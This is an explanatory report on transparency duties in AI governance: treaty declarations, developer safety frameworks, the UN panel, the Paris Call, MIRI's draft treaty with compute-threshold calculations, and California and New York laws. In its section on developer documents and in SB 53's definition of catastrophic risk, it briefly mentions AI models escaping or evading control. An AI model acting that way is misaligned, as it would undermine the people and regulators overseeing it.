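# Transparency duties in international AI governance: what states and developers can be made to disclose

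## Who must disclose what, and to whom

A transparency duty is an obligation to give specified information to a specified recipient by a specified time. Listed companies owe such duties to their shareholders, and states that join arms control treaties owe them to one another. The debate in artificial intelligence (AI) governance is about which duties should fall on developers (the companies and public organisations that train AI models) and on the states where they work. Most of this debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Few organisations can build these models, and those that do know far more about them than any government does.

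Researchers have proposed for some years that an international body should collect information about AI systems. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies, describes a 2023 plan by Mulgan and others for a Global AI Observatory, which would keep a worldwide database of incidents and a registry of the most important AI systems. Fortune (2024) reported that scientists had called for a body that would make states adopt "model registration, disclosure, and tripwires". As of December 2026, no international body can demand any of this from a developer. Some national and regional laws do compel disclosure, and several groups of governments have asked for more.

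### The parts of a duty

Any transparency duty must answer five questions: who discloses, what, to whom, when, and with what penalty for failing to. Much of the discussion about openness in AI leaves at least one of these answers vague. For example, "Developers should be transparent about risks" specifies a discloser and a broad subject but no recipient, deadline or penalty, so a court could not enforce it. An enforceable rule might require a developer to tell its national regulator in writing about any theft of model weights (the numbers learned in training, which let whoever holds them run the model) within 72 hours of discovering it, or pay a fine.

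Four kinds of transparency duty typically differ in who must disclose what, and to whom. A declaration is a formal statement by a state to the agency, and it need not be public. A public report is a document that anyone may read, published by a state, a developer or the agency. An incident notification informs its recipient of a harmful or dangerous event and is due within a fixed time of the event's discovery. A public-awareness duty requires a state or a developer to inform, educate or consult people, which takes more than putting a document on a website.

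| | Declaration | Public report | Incident notification | Public-awareness duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | A state | Usually a developer | A developer, then its state | Usually a state |
| What | Computing facilities, large training runs | Test results, known risks, safety measures | A harmful or dangerous event | Explanations, warnings, plans open to comment |
| To whom | The agency, sometimes other states | Anyone | A national regulator, then the agency and affected states | The public, including people who would never look for a document |
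| When | On a fixed calendar, or before a run starts | At a model's release and after major changes | Within hours or days of discovery | Continuously |
| Penalty | Censure, loss of treaty benefits | A fine, where national law provides one | A fine, where national law provides one | Rarely any |

Notice before a training run gives the recipient a chance to object, while a report after release only informs it. A regulator can fine a company that fails to disclose, but when a state fails to, an international body can usually do little beyond publishing the fact, withdrawing some benefit of membership or asking other states to act. Declarations by states therefore depend heavily on each state wanting the arrangement to continue.

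### Recipients and purposes

A national regulator can issue orders and fines, but only to developers within its reach. The agency can compare declarations from many states and notice a gap, but it has no police to enforce compliance. Disclosure to other states matters when rivals want reassurance about each other, but other states are also the audience from which a government most wants to hide things. Accredited experts, outside specialists whom a government or the agency has approved to examine a model, can interpret test data that would mean little to a diplomat. The public includes journalists, customers and courts, but also criminals, and information can't be withdrawn once it is published.

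Recipients may not be able to use the information they are sent. A ministry without engineers, for example, gains little from a thousand pages of test logs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations (UN) body, found in its preliminary report that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. This is a practical argument for accredited experts and for an agency whose technical staff smaller states could share.

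Governments want disclosure for several reasons, and each requires informing different people. Legislators and ministries need information to make policy. Rival states need some of it to believe that the other side is keeping a bargain. Regulators and courts need it to hold a developer to its promises, and people in danger need a warning. Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model it is testing can break into a widely used hospital record system. The maker of that system needs the technical details the same day. The regulator needs the test records to judge whether the developer kept to its own safety framework (its published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks). Another government may want to know that such a model exists and that the developer has secured it, but it doesn't need the method of attack. Hospital staff need a plain instruction to install the repair once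 there is one. Publishing everything at once would inform attackers as well as hospitals, while telling only the regulator would leave the hospitals exposed. The usual remedy is graded access, which gives different recipients different amounts of the same information.

### How a treaty reaches a company

Treaties bind the states that join them and normally place no duty on companies, so negotiators who want information from developers have to get it through governments. For example, a treaty might oblige members to declare every training run above a certain total of FLOP (computer arithmetic operations, used to measure a run's size). Each member would then pass a law requiring developers on its territory to report such runs to a regulator, which would compile the reports so that the government could send a declaration to the treaty's agency. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical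 plants similarly report to a national authority, which declares them to the treaty's organisation in The Hague. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and the draft treaties that researchers have written also address states.

Under such an arrangement, a developer that conceals a run answers to its regulator, and the state answers to the agency for the missing entry. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars the state from using the inadequacy of its own law as an excuse. But the agency sees only what the government passes on, and a government that regards a developer as a national asset has reasons not to ask it hard questions.

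Disclosure is harder to require in a state that stays outside the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so a developer there would have no duty to disclose anything to the agency. This gap could leave most AI computing power uncovered. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China hosted 15%. A treaty that neither country joined would apply, at most, in the countries that host the remaining 10%.

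Members of an agreement can still regulate developers from states outside it. *International AI Institutions* lists extraterritorial regulation as an alternative to building new bodies. A jurisdiction with a large market sets conditions for everyone who sells there, and companies may then follow the same practice elsewhere (the "Brussels effect"). The EU's AI Act already affects American developers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relayed a press report that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. The Commission could ask without the United States joining any agreement, and it can follow up with stronger measures, up to fines and removal from the market.

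That power has limits. In the same issue, Uuk summarised an open letter in which three civil society groups, with members of the European Parliament and researchers, told EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. Market access also gives the EU little leverage over a developer that keeps its strongest model for internal use or sells it only to its own government, and no market rule can make a foreign state declare a military data centre. States that control supplies might be able to compel more disclosure. The panel counted several steps in the production of AI chips at which one supplier holds 80% or more of the world market, and states that host such suppliers could in principle make sales conditional on disclosure. They would first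 need to agree among themselves, and they would be using a trade restriction to force disclosure that a treaty would obtain by consent.

*International AI Institutions* adds a caution about treaties, noting that US policy has moved towards non-binding agreements and that states more often extend existing institutions than create new ones. Most of what governments did about AI disclosure in 2026 fits these trends.

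### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, according to CADE, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They assess the science but may not prescribe policy, and nothing in their mandate lets them demand documents from developers or declarations from states. The resolution also limits them to the non-military domain, which excludes the facilities that rival governments would most like to know about.

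The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its most important finding for transparency duties is that developers design most of the methods others use to evaluate the developers' models and that, although some laws mandate disclosure, "government experts primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". Business Standard reported this dependence without mentioning those laws, which makes the situation sound worse than the panel found it. The finding also has less support than its prominence suggests, because the panel cites only one source for this passage, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose first author, Yoshua Bengio, co-chairs the panel. The finding is a considered expert judgement, and the panel did not count what governments actually receive.

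The panel also reported that leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but that they define the thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them. It compared AI with medicines and aircraft, where independent safety assessment is standard. It found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding law to voluntary codes, but judged the evidence of their real-world effect to be thin.

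The panel's report served as the scientific starting point for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) puts attendance at 170 countries. In 2025, a UN trade body counted 118 countries that took no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Finlay and her co-author Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the Dialogue's work on safe and secure AI. They want developers to publish their safety protocols, and they want clear monitoring and reporting of incidents after a model's release. They also complained that scientists and diplomats work on separate tracks, and asked for a formal channel from the panel to the Dialogue before its second meeting, in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so any duty its participants favour would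 still need a treaty or a national law.

### Calls and pledges in the autumn of 2026

Governments' proposals became more specific after a summer in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to the Hindustan Times, the signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, to be required to test models before deployment, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification (checking by someone else that a declaration or report is true and complete), and convene states when AI systems cross agreed capability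 thresholds.

Counts of the signatories differ. The Hindustan Times reported 22 leaders; Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission; and BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported 20 countries. The list also stayed open to new signatories. The absences are clearer and matter more. Stanciuc named the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as countries that had not signed. The Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, so it does not require even the signatories' own developers to disclose anything.

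The Élysée published France's own text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November, and this time companies signed alongside governments. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* listed six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also named Japan, which certainly attended the meeting. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

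The Paris text is more detailed than the September one. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers promised to inform the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate those systems. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and gather them in one public repository. How much they publish will depend largely on who decides which results are sensitive. The signatories also agreed to strengthen early warning and the notification of serious incidents, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

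The Paris Call specifies who should disclose what, and to whom, but it attaches no penalty. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported the complaint of the French safety group CeSIA that the text lacks a means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to its content but expected it to fail unless regulators followed it up. The objection is fair, though the pledge has one advantage over a treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic could sign it even though their own government did not, but they are equally free to abandon it.

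### Plans for something firmer

Later in November the EU returned to the idea of a global pact. Uuk summarised reporting by the *Financial Times* that Brussels hoped Washington would be more receptive after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said Brussels was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. This diplomatic push imposes no duties on states, though a ratified pact could. For the moment the AI Act remains the EU's only means of compelling a foreign developer to provide information.

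The United Kingdom, absent from the September list, takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. According to El Balad's *كندا*, an Arabic-language news report, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, oblige developers to be open about the risks they discover, and let independent experts test the most advanced models. He has asked Britain's AI Security Institute to work with industry on new international standards. The G20 has no power to legislate, so any obligation on developers would again depend on what each member enacts at home.

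Canada's proposal comes closest to a standing body. In September its prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested an AI counterpart to the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations about it. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said this "technology stability board" would evaluate models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. In November Carney raised AI governance more broadly with China's president, Xi Jinping. He wanted cooperation, at a minimum, on monitoring methods and lessons from incidents, according to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*. On 3 December Solomon said the need for a board had become more urgent, but Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that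 he did not directly answer whether anyone had confirmed it would be created.

A board modelled on the Financial Stability Board would be poorly suited to testing unreleased AI models. The Financial Stability Board leaves bank inspections to national supervisors, and its charter creates no legal obligations. A similar board for AI could ask its member states for information and embarrass those that refused. But testing unreleased models requires access to a developer's most closely guarded product, and the developer would have to give the board that access only where a member state's law required it.

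## What states declare to an international body

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the first binding international treaty on AI, would require states that join it to declare very little. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. Researchers have drafted much stronger treaties, under which governments would list AI chips by serial number and hand over training code before a training run starts. States already file comparable lists of nuclear material and dangerous chemicals, which gives some idea of whether such duties are realistic.

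### The Council of Europe convention

The convention's transparency principle, Article 8, is a single sentence requiring each party to have measures that ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks" of AI, including ways to identify AI-generated content. It does not specify who must disclose, to whom, by when or under what penalty, so each government decides. A government may also conclude that it needs no new measures, because the parties promise only to "adopt or maintain" them and, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), existing laws can be enough.

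A few other articles are more concrete, but they only require disclosure within each country. Where an AI system can significantly affect human rights, parties must ensure that the relevant information is documented and given to the authorities entitled to see it. Where appropriate, the people affected should also receive enough information to contest a decision.

Article 24 requires each party to report to the other members within two years of joining and "periodically" after that. Each report describes what the government has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies. The Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the member governments, will decide the format. A government could fill its report with statutes, guidance and court rulings without mentioning any data centre or model.

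Article 25 is closer to a warning system. It requires parties to exchange, "as appropriate", useful information about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks found in research or in private companies. Each government decides what is appropriate.

The Council of Europe's AI convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private developers, each party must declare, when it signs or ratifies, whether it will apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". These measures may be voluntary, according to the *Explanatory Report*, so a state could meet this obligation with an industry code of conduct. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three such declarations. Norway will apply the principles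 to private actors, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU.

A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, regretted that the draft convention did not cover public and private actors equally. It hoped that reporting, peer pressure and later interpretation by the Conference would bring progress over time. But much of frontier AI would stay outside the convention even if every party chose Norway's option. The convention doesn't apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

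No state is required to report yet. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, and in late October the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatures but no other ratification. The EU's ratification does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member state of the Council. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three would most likely have to come from the 15 Council members that have signed, which include Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If the other four ratifications arrived before the end of December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, and the first reports would be due by April 2029.

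Governments have ordinary reasons for delaying ratification. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news analysis, points out that ratification can require a parliamentary vote, a legal review and new domestic law. Ratification would also start the work of the Conference, which could in time develop shared expectations of what members should do. Signing brings a government credit and requires little of it. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose work the article discusses, calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far serves mainly to show where governments stand. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does already require signatories to avoid acts that would defeat the purpose of the treaty they signed.

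### What the draft treaties would add

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, is the most demanding draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence. The treaty would ban any training run above 1e24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and any further training of an existing model above 1e23 FLOP. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2e25 FLOP, so the ban would cover every model at today's frontier. To help police the ban, states would send their declarations to a new International Superintelligence Agency. MIRI calls the draft's numbers best guesses that need further study.

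Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each government would have to find every large cluster of AI chips in its jurisdiction and move the chips into facilities it had declared to the agency. By the same date, it would have to submit a list of the chips in each cluster, with their location, type, number, connections to each other and, where available, serial numbers. It would have to update the list at least every 90 days. Broken and surplus chips would stay on the list and count as working chips until the agency certified their destruction.

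A cluster would go on the register once its capacity exceeded 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI sets one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over any network. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building are enough. MIRI put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025 and noted that individuals rarely own them. Owners of smaller sets could keep them outside the declared facilities, provided they didn't network them into a larger cluster or move them between sites to avoid monitoring. (The draft covers clusters above 16 and exempts those below 16, so a cluster of exactly 16 is in neither group.)

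A government would also have to notify the agency of any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, at least 14 days in advance. The transfer could not go ahead unless the agency had the chance to observe it. For exports, the sending and receiving states would agree with the agency on the route, custody and receipt. The duty has no minimum quantity, so taken literally it covers the sale of a single chip.

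Training runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP would need a report before they began, while smaller runs would need neither a report nor approval. The report would have to contain all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the state would have to give the agency's staff supervised access to all the data. The agency could ask for further documents and for copies of the model during training. If it did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the agency could extend that period as often as it liked, subject to appeal. It could also refuse a run if its staff had too little access to the data, so the report would in practice be an application for a licence.

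Under the MIRI draft, states outside the treaty would not have to declare anything, but members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment. So a government would join and make declarations partly to keep its supply of chips.

Other proposals would require less of states. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft treaty for a global cap on computing power relies on states to report how much AI hardware they have and where it is. These totals would show whether a country has enough chips for a forbidden training run but, unlike serial numbers, would not let an inspector check that the chips in a particular data center are the ones the country declared.

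Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a "conditional" treaty in 2025 that would let developers train above a computing threshold if they submitted to audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project whose risks were unacceptable. A report of planned computing power would then mainly identify the projects that need an audit. It could be much shorter than MIRI's, because the auditors would examine the rest themselves.

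*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines a slower route, the framework convention, in which states first agree on general obligations and institutions and negotiate the detailed rules later. States protected the ozone layer this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained few hard duties, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 added limits on named chemicals and annual reports of production and trade. The Council of Europe's convention is also a framework, and its preamble allows for further instruments, so its parties could in principle add a protocol on chips and training runs. But such a protocol would fit badly because the convention leaves out defence and most unreleased systems. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only after the convention enters into force, with the consent of every party.

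### A worked example

Suppose a university laboratory in a member state of the MIRI treaty owns sixteen H100s and wants to train a language model on them for 30 days. Each chip can perform at most 990 trillion operations a second. Training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The cluster therefore performs

16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

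At this speed, a training run would reach the 1e22 FLOP reporting threshold in about 18 days and the 1e24 ceiling in about five years. The planned 30-day run comes to 1.6e22 FLOP, so the state has to report it, but a 17-day run would need no report. The draft's definition of a training run doesn't combine successive runs on the same model, so an annex would have to stop developers from splitting one long run into several short ones.

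The state's first register is due on day 120 after the treaty enters into force. The laboratory's chips are not on it, because sixteen H100s do not exceed the limit of 16. The training run still needs a report, because that duty depends on the size of the run, regardless of where it takes place. If the laboratory wants to start on day 150, the state should file its report, with the code and the estimate of 1.6e22 FLOP, by day 120. If the agency has not answered by day 150, training can start, and it finishes on day 180.

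If the laboratory buys a third eight-chip server for delivery on day 200, the state must notify the agency of the transfer by day 186. With 24 chips, the laboratory owns a covered cluster, so the state must also declare the building (or move the chips to a facility it has already declared) and open it to monitoring. If the state filed its first register on day 120, the next update is due by day 210, and all 24 chips must appear in it.

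Larger clusters reach both thresholds much sooner:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 1e22 FLOP | Time to 1e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

These times assume 40% utilisation throughout, which is generous for very large clusters.

The table shows that a register can do little by itself. With about 325 H100s, which would cost some $10 million at MIRI's price, a developer could start a run just after one 90-day update and reach the 1e24 ceiling before the next. The lists filed at both updates would be accurate but would not reveal the run. With 100,000 chips, a developer could reach the ceiling overnight. For large clusters, therefore, the agency needs reports filed before training, and these help only if it can detect unreported runs. This is why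 MIRI combines its register with continuous monitoring of how the chips are used, which may include operators' declarations of what their chips are doing.

### Nuclear and chemical declarations

Politicians most readily mention nuclear arms control as a model. Members of the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133 for a resolution that called, among other things, for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The nuclear model involves a lot of routine reporting. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons conclude safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and account to it for their nuclear material. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare any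 chemical weapons they hold and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state lists | Nuclear material by amount and place; designs of facilities | Weapons; plants that make or use listed chemicals | Chips in large clusters; planned training runs |
| Threshold | Very low: a state may ask to exempt up to 1 kg of plutonium | From 100 g a year for laboratories making the most dangerous agents to 30 tonnes for bulk chemicals such as phosgene | More than 16 H100-equivalents; 1e22 FLOP |
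| First declaration | About 30 days after entry into force | 30 days after entry into force | 120 days after entry into force |
| Updates | Monthly, when stocks change | Yearly, for the past year and the year ahead | At least every 90 days |
| Advance notice | About two weeks before packing, for larger exports | 30 days, for transfers of the most dangerous agents | 14 days for chips; before the start for runs |

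MIRI's 14-day notice of chip transfers is close to the IAEA's rule for exports, and its 120-day deadline for a first register is longer than either older regime allows. But nuclear operators already kept careful accounts of what they held, while companies have sold AI chips for years without any government recording who has them. Many states would therefore have to trace the chips before they could register them.

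Like nuclear material, chips can be physically counted by inspectors, and few companies can make the best ones. The IAEA compares what enters a nuclear plant with what leaves it and treats a shortfall as a reason to investigate. A chip agency that monitored the factories, as MIRI proposes, could similarly calculate how many chips should still exist by subtracting those it had seen destroyed from the total ever made. The exemption for small clusters would make a shortfall harder to interpret, because a thousand chips missing from the registers may be spread legally across a hundred offices or kept together in one hidden facility.

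AI chips, like many industrial chemicals, have both peaceful and dangerous uses. Armies used phosgene as a weapon in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits peaceful uses and sets declaration thresholds that rise as the danger of the chemical falls. AI chips have no comparable scale of danger, because the same chip can serve customers and train a forbidden model on the same day. An operator can switch a cluster between tasks with a few commands, whereas a chemical plant usually needs new equipment to change its product, and an inspector may be able to see the changes.

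Unlike a report that a store holds eight kilograms of plutonium, a report containing all of a developer's training code gives its reader the very thing it declares. Anyone who obtained the code could copy it for free, and the developer might never know. An operator can also declare one program and run another, so the agency would have to compare the declared code with the actual work of the chips. MIRI lists re-running declared workloads at an agency facility as one way to do so.

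Declarations can also miss a secret programme. Iraq declared nuclear material to the IAEA through the 1980s while it ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, and inspectors uncovered most of it only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, under which states also declare uranium mines, some research that uses no nuclear material, and workshops that make centrifuge parts. States that accept it have 180 days to file this wider declaration. MIRI applies the lesson by including chip factories and their main suppliers in declarations from the start. Miotti and Wasil's self-reported totals would be closer to the narrower requirements that Iraq was able to satisfy while hiding its programme.

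### Who reads the declarations

Under the MIRI draft, declarations would go to the agency's technical staff, who could not share information about a declared run with other governments unless they found a violation. If they did, every member would receive enough information to judge the case. The IAEA also keeps the details of states' nuclear accounts confidential. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more open among its members, because its secretariat routinely passes each state's declarations to the others on request.

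If only the international agency can read states' declarations, a government's confidence in its rivals depends entirely on its confidence in the agency. If all members can read them, each can compare a rival's list with its own intelligence, but every member also learns where its rivals keep their chips. Governments would probably be more willing to show all members the number of chips in their country than the chips' exact location, and would hardly be willing to share training code at all.

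The drafts would give the public almost no information. The MIRI draft's provisions on chips and training runs do not require anyone to publish anything, so people living beside a declared data centre would have no right under the treaty to learn that it was on the register. The Council of Europe's convention does not require its parties to publish their reports either, though its Conference may hold public hearings. At present, the most informative documents a citizen can read are the short declarations by Norway, Ukraine and the EU about private companies.

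A treaty could make more information public without exposing much. Nine states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed in 1997 to publish annual figures for their civil plutonium through the IAEA. An AI treaty could similarly have its agency publish each member's total H100-equivalents, the number of runs it had reported, and whether its declarations arrived on time. Locations, code and developers' names could stay confidential. Journalists and legislators could then at least see which governments were late, and researchers could compare the totals with chip sales.

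### Objections to the drafts

MIRI sets low thresholds because it holds that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and that nobody can tell in advance which further step would produce it. On that view, an agency has to watch activity far below the frontier, and the inconvenience to laboratories is small compared with the risk. Governments that think the danger is real but more distant might still want declarations to reassure one another, but they would have good reason to start with the few clusters that can train frontier models and to exempt universities.

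The demand for training code is the hardest part to defend to those governments. Developers guard their methods more closely than almost anything else, and all five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats on the agency's governing council. American developers would fear that their code might reach China or Russia, and Chinese developers would fear that theirs might reach the United States. MIRI's proposal would limit what the staff may share, but that wouldn't prevent theft. A less intrusive report could contain the planned FLOP, the chips, the dates and a digital fingerprint of the code. The code itself would stay with the developer and be inspected there. The agency would learn less before training began, but it could still check later whether the developer had changed the code.

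The number of sites is a more practical problem. The IAEA monitors roughly 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. A threshold of 16 H100s would cover universities, hospitals, banks and small companies, and the transfer rule would add a notice for every sale. Raising the threshold would reduce the burden but leave less time to find a hidden cluster. In the worked example, a cluster of 16 H100s needs five years to reach 1e24 FLOP, while one of 80 needs one year. An agency with other ways of finding a hidden cluster within a year could reasonably accept a threshold of 80. The transfer rule could also start at eight or sixteen chips with little loss, provided sellers kept records of smaller sales and the agency could look for buyers who split their orders.

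Progress in algorithms is the more serious difficulty, because it weakens any fixed threshold even if every state complies. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If that pace continued for three years, a training run at MIRI's ceiling of 1e24 FLOP would achieve what had previously taken about 2.3e25 FLOP, slightly more than the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Given the plausible range, the gain over three years could be anywhere from sixfold to 150-fold.

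The agency could lower its thresholds to keep pace. Under the MIRI draft, its Director-General could do so at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse unless a majority of the governing council approved it within 30 days. That is fast for a treaty, since members often take years to ratify an amendment. But lower thresholds would also cover more people. At the eight-month pace, the reporting floor of 1e22 FLOP would have to fall to about 4.4e20 after three years to catch models of the same ability, and the university's sixteen chips could do that much work in 19 hours. The state would then have to send the agency a report on that work, with all the code.

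MIRI also proposes banning research that makes training more efficient. If the ban worked, the thresholds would remain useful for longer and the registers would stay manageable. But efficiency research needs far less equipment than a large training run, so a register of chips would do little to reveal it.

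## What AI developers publish

Developers know the most about what their finished models can do, because their staff have tested them with tools and access that few outsiders get. A register of chips and training runs would not give an agency this information. Outsiders therefore learn about the dangers of frontier AI largely from documents that developers write about their own products. Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily. California and the EU now require them, and New York will from January 2027, but much of the same information goes to different readers depending on the rules.

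### The documents

The safety framework is the most general of these documents, covering all of a developer's frontier models, including ones it has not built yet. It lists the abilities the developer considers dangerous, such as giving someone real help in building a biological weapon, and describes how staff test for them and what the company will do if a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework.

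A model report covers one model and normally comes out on the day of release. Most developers call it a system card or model card. It gives results from the tests the developer promised in its framework, describes the safeguards, and may name outside testers.

A training-data summary describes where the developer got the text, images and other material used to train the model. Authors and publishers are particularly interested in it because it may show that a developer copied their work. Technical documentation gives more detail about the model's design, training and limits to regulators and to downstream companies, which build the model into their own products.

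The newest kind of document summarizes the risks from models used inside the company. Developers use new models for their own coding and experiments, sometimes long before release, and a model that escapes control there can do damage even if no customer has ever used it. California and New York require large developers to send these summaries confidentially to a state office.

### From the Seoul commitments to state law

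In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, governments obtained the first collective promise from AI developers to publish safety frameworks. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. Nobody could penalise a company that missed the date. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted twelve developers that published a framework after the summit.

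California made publication compulsory from 1 January 2026 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, counting compute used for any later fine-tuning. This threshold is a hundred times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its top speed would take about 29 days to reach it. A developer that trains such a model counts as a "large frontier developer", and must disclose the most, if it and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

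A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of internal use. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material modification with a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and outsiders' role in them. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes discrimination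 and small frauds, even if they become widespread.

Every three months the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The state's public-records law does not apply to these summaries.

Smaller frontier developers have to publish much less. Their reports must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the developer's website and a means of contact, but don't have to mention safety tests. These developers also don't have to publish a framework. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no sales and no released model could therefore train a model with more than 1e26 FLOP without having to publish anything under SB 53.

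New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of those in the version she had signed the previous December. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

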